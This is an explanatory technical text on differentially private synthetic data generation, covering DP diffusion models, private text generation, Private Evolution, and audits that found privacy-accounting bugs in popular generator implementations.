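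In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022) trained diffusion models with DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise. They expected diffusion models to tolerate this better than GANs because the diffusion loss is a regression with a fixed target for each image, whereas a GAN's generator is trained against a discriminator that changes every round.

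A diffusion model's network also has a simpler task than a GAN's generator, because it turns random numbers into an image in many small steps instead of one. On a toy dataset with two columns, Dockhorn and colleagues found that the diffusion network was much smoother, meaning its output changed less sharply with its input. Smoother functions are generally easier to learn, which helps when the privacy budget allows few training steps.

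A privately trained network makes errors at each step of generation. Adding a little noise during generation and then removing it can correct some of these errors. On the MNIST digits at ε = 1, this lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 50.4 to 34.2. FID compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images, and lower is better. Classifiers trained on the two sets of images were equally accurate, so the improvement was only in how the images looked.

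### Many noise draws per image

The loss on a single image varies widely with the noise the program draws. Ordinary training averages out this variation over hundreds of thousands of steps, but private training cannot run that many steps within its privacy budget. Dockhorn and colleagues therefore introduced noise multiplicity. For each image in a batch, the program draws K noisy versions, averages the K losses, computes one gradient from the average and clips it.

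Suppose a network has one weight, the clipping norm is 1, and four noise draws for the same image give gradients of 3, −2, 2 and −1. Their average is 0.5, which clipping leaves unchanged. With a single draw, the image would contribute either 1 or −1 after clipping, and half the time it would push the weight in the wrong direction.

The extra draws do not weaken the privacy guarantee because the proof for DP-SGD depends only on the length of the clipped gradient, which is at most C for any K. Before counting any benefit from sampling, each step has a Rényi divergence of α/(2σ²), which does not depend on K. If the program instead used each image in 32 times as many steps, ε would rise nearly sixfold. Computing time does grow with K.

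These are results on MNIST at ε = 1. The last column shows how well a classifier trained on the generated digits recognized real ones.

| Noise draws per image | FID | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 91.7% |
| 4 | 57.1 | 92.8% |
| 8 | 44.8 | 94.1% |
| 32 | 34.8 | 94.4% |

The strength of the noise added to training images also matters. Strong noise leaves only the coarse outline of an image, so the network learns overall structure from those examples. At ε = 0.2, switching to a configuration that trains more often on strong noise raised classifier accuracy from 49.2% to 84.4%.

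A hospital that wants only a classifier could train one with DP-SGD on the real images and skip the synthetic data. Dockhorn and colleagues compared the two approaches. On MNIST at ε = 1, a convolutional network, the usual type for images, reached 88.2% accuracy when trained privately on real digits and 95.3% when trained normally on synthetic ones. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, was more accurate when trained privately on real data in all six of their comparisons.

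The result for convolutional networks is partly due to a weak baseline. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023) trained a private classifier on real digits with better techniques and reached 99.1% accuracy at ε = 10, compared with 98.6% for a classifier trained on their synthetic digits. A synthetic dataset is still more flexible, because users can train any number of different models on it.

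Colour photographs were much harder to generate privately. Dockhorn and colleagues trained a diffusion model privately from scratch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and it had an FID of 97.7. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues could not recognise any of the ten classes in its images.

### Starting from public images

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues first trained a diffusion model on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled photographs, which they shrank to 32 × 32 pixels. They added no noise for privacy in this stage, called pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on private images with DP-SGD at ε = 10. The model had more than 80 million weights, about 45 times as many as the models of Dockhorn and colleagues.

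They extended noise multiplicity by also flipping and cropping each image, and averaged the gradients from up to 128 versions before clipping. They also trained mostly on medium noise, which lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 11.6 to 9.8. A pretrained network can already remove faint noise from any photograph and begin generating from pure noise. The picture's content takes shape at the noise levels in between, where the network most needs to learn from the private data.

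A classifier trained on 50,000 of the synthetic CIFAR-10 images correctly classified 72.9% of real ones. Training on a million images raised accuracy to 86.0%, and combining five classifiers raised it to 88.0%. Generating more images is post-processing, so ε stayed the same. In 2022, five of the same researchers had pretrained private classifiers on public images and fine-tuned them on the real photographs. Those classifiers reached 96.6% at ε = 8, so using synthetic data substantially lowered accuracy here.

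Camelyon17 is a harder test of pretraining because its microscope images of lymph node tissue look nothing like ImageNet. The task is to detect tumour cells. The 302,436 training images come from three hospitals, and the test images come from another hospital that stains its tissue differently. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 steps with batches of 16,384, so each image was used about 11 times.

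| Training data for the classifier | Privacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | ε = 10 | 91.1% |
| Real images, best private classifier of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues | ε = 10 | 90.5% |
| Real images, best result under the benchmark's formal rules | none | 92.1% |
| Real images, best result of any kind | none | 96.5% |

The classifier that scored 96.5% was also pretrained on a large collection of web images. The 5.4-point gap therefore combines the accuracy lost to privacy, the accuracy lost by using synthetic data and the accuracy gained from more public data. The ε of 10 also leaves out the privacy loss from tuning. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues chose the model's settings by comparing its images with the private training images, and most papers in this area ignore the privacy loss from this step.

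Pretraining on public images can help more if they resemble the private ones. *PRIVIMAGE* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2023) uses part of the privacy budget to choose such images. It trains a classifier on ImageNet, assigns each private image to the closest ImageNet categories, counts how often each category appears and adds Gaussian noise to the counts. It then pretrains only on public images from the most common categories and fine-tunes with DP-SGD. If the private photographs show horses and the public ones show only bees and zebras, the counts might be 3 for zebras and 0 for bees. Noise might change these to 2.7 and 1.5, and the model would still pretrain on zebras. Adding the Rényi divergences of the noisy counts and the DP-SGD steps gives the total privacy loss.

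At ε = 10 on CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on PrivImage's output reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 30.4% for the method of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues. But Li and colleagues reran that method with a model of 1.8 million weights, and it does much better at its original, larger size. Their comparison shows that well-chosen public data helps a small model, but not that a small model with such data beats a large one. They say they used 1% of ImageNet as public data, though they list 64,000 images for CIFAR-10, which is about 5%.

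Later methods use DP-SGD for less of the training. Ponomareva and colleagues describe DP-LDM, which compresses images into a shorter list of numbers and privately trains only about a tenth of the model's weights. Another method, dp-promise, makes use of the noise that diffusion training already adds to images. It counts the noise in the noisiest versions towards the privacy guarantee and trains on them without DP-SGD. It uses DP-SGD only on the less noisy versions. Papers often use different architectures, public data and accountants, so their scores are hard to compare. A 2025 benchmark, DPImageBench, tested twelve methods under the same conditions, and privately trained diffusion models with a stage such as public pretraining did best overall.

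### Language models that write synthetic text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the program draws a token using these probabilities. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

To make synthetic restaurant reviews, a publisher puts a short label, such as the type of business and the score, in front of each real review. The publisher then fine-tunes a pretrained language model on the labelled reviews with DP-SGD, and the model generates a new review for each label it is given. If the mix of labels is based on label counts from the real data, the publisher has to add noise to those counts as well.

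Many publishers use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Ponomareva and colleagues report that it improves private synthetic text considerably. They also warn that the privacy guarantee applies to the unit whose gradient is clipped. If the program splits an article into paragraphs and clips the gradient of each one, the guarantee at ε covers only individual paragraphs, not the whole article.

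Larger models usually produce better synthetic text but take more resources to train privately. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Tan and others that narrows the quality gap between small and large models. A topic model, pretrained on public text, assigns a topic to each private document. The method publishes a noisy count of documents per topic, fine-tunes a small language model to write a document for a given topic, and then generates documents in the proportions of the noisy counts. With 140 million weights, this model produced text as good as or slightly better than that of an ordinary fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion, especially at small ε. As in PrivImage, the count captures the broad distribution using little of the privacy budget, so the model has less to learn from noisy gradients, which use more of it.

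A publisher can also adjust the mix of synthetic documents after generation. The program groups the synthetic documents into clusters, assigns each private document to the nearest cluster, and uses noisy counts of these assignments to decide how many synthetic documents to keep from each. Because this step reads the real data again, it uses part of the privacy budget. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest using most of the budget for training, for example ε = 9 out of 10.

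In 2025 Kong and Syed used text to create synthetic images from private photo albums. They captioned the albums, fine-tuned language models on the captions with differential privacy, and passed the models' synthetic captions to an ordinary image generator. The method suits photographs that words can describe, but not screenshots or pictures full of text.

### Private Evolution

DP-SGD requires access to a model's weights, which many companies keep secret. Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, avoid training altogether. Their method, Private Evolution, needs a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model, that can generate random images and make variations of a given image. It works as follows:

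1. The program requests an initial set of random images, using any public facts about the private data in the request.
2. An embedding network turns every real and generated image into a list of numbers that describes its content. Each real image then votes for the generated image with the closest list.
3. The program adds Gaussian noise to every vote count and sets the counts below a threshold to zero.
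4. It picks generated images at random, in proportion to their noisy counts.
5. It requests variations of the chosen images, which become the set for the next round.

The accounting is simpler than for DP-SGD because the method does not sample records, so the calculation involves no mixture distributions. Each real image has one vote, so adding an image raises one count by 1, and the L2 sensitivity is 1 however many generated images there are. One round is therefore a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/σ. The squares of the μ values add across rounds, so T rounds have μ = √T/σ, the same as a single release with noise σ/√T. Balle and Wang's formula converts this to an (ε, δ) pair.

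For example, sixteen rounds with σ = 8 lose as much privacy as a single release with σ = 2. Both give ε = 2.0 at δ = 0.00001, the same as the hospital's 100 noisy counts.

The number of generated images affects quality but not ε. With 10,000 real images and 1,000 generated ones, each generated image gets ten votes on average, and noise with σ = 8 is tolerable. With 10,000 generated images, the average is one vote, far below the noise. The threshold removes many of the counts that consist only of noise.

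For labeled data, the program runs the procedure separately for each class. Each record votes in only one class, so the guarantee stays the same. If a patient has several images, the publisher can protect the patient by scaling down the patient's votes until their squares add up to at most 1.

The foundation model never receives a real image. The company that runs it sees only requests that depend on the noisy votes, so the guarantee also holds against that company.

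Lin and colleagues reached an FID of 7.87 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.67 with a model pretrained on ImageNet, while private fine-tuning had needed ε = 32 to reach a similar score. The method also worked on two sets of 100 photographs, each showing one of the researchers' cats, which is far too little data for most private training. On Camelyon17, classifiers trained on its output reached 80.3% accuracy at ε = 10, compared with 91.1% for the fine-tuning method of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues pretrained their classifier on ImageNet and Lin and colleagues did not, which may account for part of the gap. But Lin and colleagues' method is also limited because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can only select from images the model already generates, however rarely.

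A publisher who has run Private Evolution can get more images without further privacy loss by requesting variations of the finished ones, because this is post-processing. Lin and colleagues made a million images this way, and an ensemble of five classifiers trained on them reached 89.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues object that Private Evolution needs another run for every new request for data, and that its privacy analysis does not cover repeated runs. Another round of voting does add to the privacy loss, but making variations of finished images requires no more voting.

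Aug-PE, a 2024 version of Private Evolution for text, uses a language model to rephrase the selected texts or fill in blanked-out words. It depends on good instructions, such as a request for reviews of steakhouses. Ponomareva and colleagues ask how anyone can write such instructions for sensitive data that nobody may read. For images unlike anything in the pretraining data, a 2025 variant replaces the foundation model with a graphics or physics simulator. For tables, Tab-PE replaces it with simple rules.

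### Choosing between the methods

Ponomareva and colleagues describe all these methods for text as ordinary procedures made private at the one operation that reads the real data, which is the gradient computation in fine-tuning and the selection in Private Evolution. Their comparison includes private inference, which makes the choice of each token private. This method places different private documents in separate prompts that request similar text, then combines the model's next-token probabilities with noise before choosing a token. Each token generated this way adds to the privacy loss, whereas generating text from a privately fine-tuned model adds none.

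| | Private fine-tuning | Private inference | Private Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Weights | Probabilities of the next token | Generated text |
| Amount of synthetic text | Unlimited | About 25 texts of 200 tokens per 1,000 private texts, at ε = 10 | Up to about the size of the private dataset |
| Private data unlike the pretraining data | Copes well | Copes moderately | Copes badly |
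| Best use | More than 10,000 records, ε around 10 | Quick prototypes and short texts | Fewer than 5,000 records, or ε below 1 |

Their general advice is to fine-tune if there is enough data and computing power, because poor quality is usually what stops people from adopting private synthetic data. For images, they recommend fine-tuned diffusion models for large datasets and Private Evolution for small datasets or strict privacy budgets. The boundary between these cases is not sharp. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, classifiers trained on PrivImage's output reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for Private Evolution, although Private Evolution used a smaller foundation model than in Lin and colleagues' work.

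### The dispute over public pretraining

Much of the quality of private models now comes from public data. The best private classifier trained only on ImageNet reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8, while one pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites these figures and argues that such results are overstated.

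Their main objection is that using publicly available data can harm people. Suppose a company takes GPT-2, a language model pretrained on web pages, fine-tunes it on customers' messages with ε = 0.1, and advertises the result as private. A man named Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only the customers' messages, and his number came from the web. Peter W. is real, and GPT-2 does reproduce his number. Its training data also included a long chat log whose participants probably did not know it had been published.

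One view is that the harm from leaked pretraining data lies in its original publication. Lin and colleagues take a similar position in their ethics statement. They write that Private Evolution protects only the records that vote, attribute leaks of pretraining data to whoever published the data or trained the model, and advise publishers to use private data that have never been online. Tramèr and colleagues argue, however, that a model can widely spread a detail that was hard to find on its original page, just as compiling scattered facts about a person can cause harm. They also worry that a leak from a model sold as private could damage trust in uses of differential privacy that protect everyone's data, such as a census.

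Their objection to the benchmarks applies even if every public image is harmless. ImageNet contains all ten classes of CIFAR-10, so a model pretrained on it has already been trained to recognise cats and aeroplanes. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million web images, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without using any of its training images, which gives those images perfect privacy (ε = 0). A high score on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect better public models and be little evidence of progress in private learning. Abadi and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-100 in 2016, but noted that its classes differ from those of CIFAR-10. Some later papers pretrained on a proprietary Google dataset and treated the freely available ImageNet as the private data.

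Public pretraining may help less when sensitive data are unlike anything on the web. On the medical image dataset PCam, one large model pretrained on web data scored 59.6% without further training, only slightly better than guessing. The Camelyon17 results of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can close much of such a gap. Berrada and others addressed the concern most directly in 2023, when they pretrained on large public collections, privately fine-tuned on chest X-rays and came close to the best non-private accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that pretraining transfers to sensitive data. But they note that the study tested few pairs of datasets and did not train a private model from scratch, so it does not show how much the public data helped.

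They also note that the best pretrained models are too large for a phone, so users may have to send their own data to a company's servers. Private Evolution addresses part of this problem, since the model's operator never sees the real records. Synthetic data can also help, because a developer can use them to train a small model that runs on the user's device.

Publishers could avoid sensitive pretraining data by using curated sources or asking for consent, though much of current models' ability comes from the size of uncurated collections. DP-RandP, a method from 2023, pretrains on images generated by random processes, which contain no personal data. Developers can also pretrain with differential privacy, as was done for VaultGemma, but so far the resulting models perform much worse than those pretrained without it.

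## 2022 to 2026: testing whether the code keeps the promise

A guarantee such as ε = 1 is proved for an idealized algorithm that draws perfectly Gaussian noise, gets the range of every column from outside the data and picks each batch by independent coin flips. The program a publisher downloads may do none of this, so researchers have begun to test these programs and have found faults in many popular ones.

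### How an audit works

A privacy audit turns the attacker's reading of ε into a measurement. The auditor chooses a target record and runs the generator many times, half the time with the record in the data and half without it. An attack inspects each output and guesses whether the record was there. Since differential privacy caps the true positive rate at e^ε times the false positive rate plus δ, the error rates give a lower bound:

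ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

The auditor can only estimate the two rates from a finite number of runs, so the formula uses the least favourable values consistent with the results. In most audits, these values come from Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are standard confidence intervals for a proportion.

Suppose a hospital claims ε = 1 for its generator, and the auditor's target is the 97-year-old farmer. The attack outputs "yes" in 300 of 1,000 runs with the farmer's record and in 50 of 1,000 runs without it, which suggests an ε of ln 6, or about 1.8. The 95% confidence limits put the true positive rate at 27.2% or more and the false positive rate at 6.5% or less, so the auditor can support a lower bound of only ln(0.272/0.065), or about 1.4, which still refutes the claim. With 100 runs of each kind and the same rates, the limits would be 21.2% and 11.3%, and the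 bound would fall to 0.6, too low to refute the claim.

The number of runs also limits how large an ε an audit can prove. If an attack makes no mistakes in 400 runs of each kind, each true error rate could still be as high as 0.92%, so the audit can prove only that ε is at least 4.7. Auditing near ε = 10 this way takes millions of runs. For programs that rely on Gaussian noise, the auditor can instead estimate the Gaussian parameter μ and convert it to ε, which takes far fewer runs.

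### Rare records and column ranges

In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) attacked generators using only the synthetic table. Their attacker trained the same kind of generator on many samples of similar data, with and without the target, then trained a classifier to tell the two sets of synthetic tables apart from features such as each column's minimum, maximum and mean. They trained the generators under attack on 1,000 rows of either Adult or Texas hospital data. The targets were five randomly chosen people and five outliers, such as patients with unusually high charges.

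Each attack's score is its advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. Without differential privacy, the randomly chosen people were almost safe, but most of the outliers were not. The attack on one outlier in the Texas dataset had an advantage above 0.995 against CTGAN. Even when the generator sampled every column independently, the attack on one record in the Adult dataset had an advantage above 0.68.

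Stadler and colleagues then tested public code for two private generators, PrivBayes and PATE-GAN, at ε = 0.1. In theory, the attacker's advantage at this ε is at most e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105, but they measured an advantage above 0.9 for two of the five Texas outliers.

The cause was a convenience feature. Both programs need the range of each numerical column and the possible values of each categorical column, and both read them from the private data. If the farmer's $410,000 is the highest income in the table, the program ends its income range there, and synthetic incomes near $400,000 can appear only when the farmer is in the data. The noise the programs add afterwards does not hide this.

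Stadler and colleagues patched the code to take this information from elsewhere. For Texas they used the public description of the dataset and records from a different year. Most outliers then had the protection the theory guarantees, but a few still did not, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They also doubt that many publishers could copy the patch, since the usual reason to share a sensitive dataset is that nothing else like it exists.

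### Auditing six generators

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, audited two implementations each of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN, a private Wasserstein GAN that had done well in the 2018 NIST contest. For each experiment they trained 10,000 models, using 6,000 to train the attack, 2,000 to choose its threshold and 2,000 to measure its errors. They kept the third set separate so that a threshold that happened to fit the second set could not inflate the result.

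Four of the six programs again read column information from the private data. In these cases, an attack that counts how many synthetic rows match parts of the target's record detected the target's presence almost perfectly. An attack based on the distance from the target to the closest synthetic row missed nine of the 16 violations that the counting attack found in 24 experiments, and did about as well as a coin flip on those nine. Many vendors base their similarity tests on the same distance.

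Annamalai and colleagues then removed this leak to test the noise itself. They built datasets to make detection as easy as possible, with only a few rows and sometimes with the target's record repeated. They also gave the attacker more access. Against PrivBayes and MST, the attacker could read the model's parameters. Against DPWGAN, the attacker could also replace the target's gradient at every training step with one that is easy to spot in the noise. These are the lower bounds on ε for three programs that claimed ε = 4:

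| Program | Attacker sees only synthetic rows | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.64 | 3.23 |
| MST (SmartNoise) | 0.00 | 3.10 |
| DPWGAN (NIST contest) | 0.00 | 3.02 |

An audit this tight can catch small errors. An old version of PrivBayes in the DataSynthesizer library added half the noise it should have. The audit measured an ε of 2.03 when the claimed value was 1, and 3.92 when it was 2. At a claimed ε of 10, the audit detected no violation, because the true value was far above the highest ε that 2,000 test runs can measure.

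Other faults removed the protection altogether. The DPWGAN in the synthcity library reused a fixed random seed, so its noise was the same in every run. The contest version had passed a review by experts, but Annamalai and colleagues broke it by setting the batch size to 1. For small ε, its accountant uses the exact number of records to decide when to stop training, so adding one person changes the number of training steps, and the synthetic rows reveal the difference. At a claimed ε of 0.1, their estimate was 35.8. That figure assumes a Gaussian curve, which a program with this fault need not follow, so its exact size is unreliable. But only an almost errorless attack could produce it, and such an attack rules out an ε of 0.1 whichever estimation method is used.

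### Why a low estimate proves little

An audit can refute a privacy claim but cannot confirm one. Its result is a lower bound on ε for one attack, one target and one group of settings, and a better attack may raise that bound. The two zeros in the table come from attacks on MST that used only the synthetic rows, yet for an attacker who sees the model, the same program's ε is at least 3.10.

The flaw in the contest DPWGAN did not show up at ordinary batch sizes, so an audit's settings matter as much as its attacks. Only a proof covers every dataset and every attacker, and it applies only to a program that follows it. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore present audits as a complement to the theory.

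Computing time also limits audits. Fitting 10,000 models on small tables took between 35 minutes and 14 hours on a 32-core server, but training a large diffusion model 10,000 times is impractical. Some newer methods plant many records in a single training run, though Annamalai and colleagues found that these methods did not yet give tight estimates. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) develops a test that works directly from the synthetic data, whatever algorithm produced them.

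### Six versions of PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN, in which teacher models vote on whether generated records look real, is one of the most popular private generators for tables. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, examined six public versions, three of them from members of the team that invented it. They found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs. Among the faults were these:

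- Two versions, including the first official release, have no teachers. A single discriminator trains on all the records, and nothing tracks the privacy loss.
- In the inventors' updated code, an indexing error gives every teacher the same records. In synthcity's version, every teacher eventually trains on all of them. Either error breaks the proof, which requires that Ana's record reach only one teacher.
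- The updated code uses λ as the scale of its noise where the algorithm calls for 1/λ. With λ = 0.001, the noise is a million times too small.
- The first release uses Python's ^ symbol to raise a number to a power, but in Python that symbol means an unrelated operation on bits.

Ganev and colleagues audited all six PATE-GAN implementations at a claimed ε of 1, using only the synthetic rows. One test used four identical records and a target outside their range, and the other used a real medical table. Every implementation exceeded ε = 1 in both tests, including the Borealis and SmartNoise versions, which divide the records correctly and whose accountants overstate the privacy loss. Ganev and colleagues suspect the cause in those two may be differences between PATE-GAN and the original voting method, which would make it a problem of theory as well as code.

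The six versions also fell short of the published accuracy. Their synthetic data lost 25% to 77% of the original paper's margin over random guessing. The first release came close to the original scores only when Ganev and colleagues let it copy the exact label counts from the training data. On a table of credit card transactions where 0.17% of rows are positive, this raised the AUROC from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.876, compared with the paper's 0.874. Part of the method's reputation may therefore come from information that its ε did not cover.

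Ganev and colleagues reported the faults to the developers in June 2024. By February 2025 none had fixed them.

### Steps outside the accounting

The reported ε covers only the steps included in the privacy accounting. Mahiou and colleagues audited four libraries of marginal methods, including their own (dpmm), by training 1,000 models with each at ε = 1. They tested for leaks from column ranges and floating-point noise.

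| Library | Column ranges | Floating-point noise |
|---|---|---|
| private-pgm | No violation found, if the user supplies the ranges | Violation |
| OpenDP | Violation | No violation found |
| synthcity | Violation | Violation |
| dpmm | No violation found, if the user supplies the ranges | No violation found |

When the user has no ranges to supply, dpmm uses part of the privacy budget to estimate them privately. It also uses some to choose how to divide numerical columns into bins, which other programs often do with the exact data.

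Floating-point leaks occur because a computer can store only finitely many numbers. Adding noise to a count of 412 can produce results that no noise value could produce from 411. If such a result appears, the likelihood ratio is infinite, however much noise the program added. The libraries that failed draw their noise with NumPy, Python's standard numerical package. A sampler can prevent these leaks by returning only values that either count could have produced.

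Privacy loss from tuning is harder to fix with better code. The PATE-GAN evaluation trains five models, draws five tables from each and keeps the best scores on real test records. A publisher who released the best table and reported the ε of one model would leave out the privacy loss from the other four. If each run has ε = 1, basic composition bounds the total at 5, and comparing the tables with the test records also reduces the privacy of the people in those records.

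Ganev and De Cristofaro report that leading companies give clients exact similarity scores for each synthetic file. These scores come from the real records and leak information about them, so a file released with its score loses its privacy guarantee even if a sound private generator produced it.

### Shuffled batches

The most widespread mismatch is in how DP-SGD samples batches. Most accountants assume Poisson sampling, but most training code, like that of Abadi and colleagues in 2016, shuffles the records and cuts the list into equal batches. Shuffling is faster because the program can read a large dataset in order and graphics processors work best with batches of one size. Many papers report the ε for Poisson sampling even though their models were trained with shuffling.

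Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much this can matter. They compared the two schemes over one epoch of 10,000 batches at δ = 10⁻⁶:

| σ | ε, Poisson sampling | ε, shuffled batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling gives hardly any protection, because reading the records in a fixed order that the attacker knows gives about 10.997.

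Shuffling can fail to hide Ana because the other records reveal which batch contains her place in the list. Suppose batches have 100 records, the clipping norm is 1 and every gradient except Ana's is −1. A batch without her place sums to −100. The batch with her place sums to −98 if her gradient is +1, or to −99 if a blank record with a gradient of zero replaces hers. When the noise is small, an attacker can identify that batch, and Ana's only remaining protection is the noise on its sum. This is a single Gaussian release with σ = 0.5, whose ε is about 11. Under Poisson sampling, the other batches don't reveal where her record is.

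The comparison reverses at extremely small δ because Poisson sampling can put Ana's record in several batches by chance, whereas a shuffled epoch uses it exactly once.

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), Annamalai, Balle and colleagues audited training runs by planting recognizable gradients. A small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1 had an empirical ε of at least 3.46 with batches of 100 but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Across their experiments, the leakage reached about four times the claim. A variant that forms the batches first and then shuffles their order did worse, with an estimate of 1.00 for a claim of 0.1. The gaps often appeared only with small batches and strong attackers, but the guarantee was supposed to cover those cases too.

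### New ways to draw a batch

A publisher can avoid the mismatch by using true Poisson sampling, which the PyTorch library Opacus offers as an option. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) reported no known earlier use of it for training on massive datasets. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (January 2026) still treated shuffling as the method used in practical code.

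In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) proposed a compromise between shuffling and Poisson sampling: in each epoch, the program puts every record into a randomly chosen batch. Each record appears exactly once, as with shuffling, but its place does not depend on anyone else's, so the other batches no longer reveal Ana's record. At the same noise, models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling. In practical settings, the privacy was similar to that of Poisson sampling or better.

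Random allocation generalizes the idea by assigning each record to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. The accounting was difficult because a record that has appeared in one step is less likely to appear in another, so the steps are not independent and an accountant cannot simply multiply their transforms. One solution is to simulate the privacy loss, but *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) notes that this typically takes more than 1/δ samples, or over a million at δ = 10⁻⁶. Feldman and Shenfeld have since found an efficient calculation, according to *Counting on Dummies* (2026).

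Batches of varying size are still awkward for hardware. A program can set a cap and drop random records from any batch that exceeds it. But then, as with fixed-size batches, Ana's record can push out someone else's, which doubles the sensitivity. Ganesh worked out the effect on privacy in 2025.

The analyses of random allocation also assume that the attacker does not know how many records each batch contains. *Counting on Dummies* studies the case where the attacker can see the batch sizes and the program adds dummy records to disguise the real counts.
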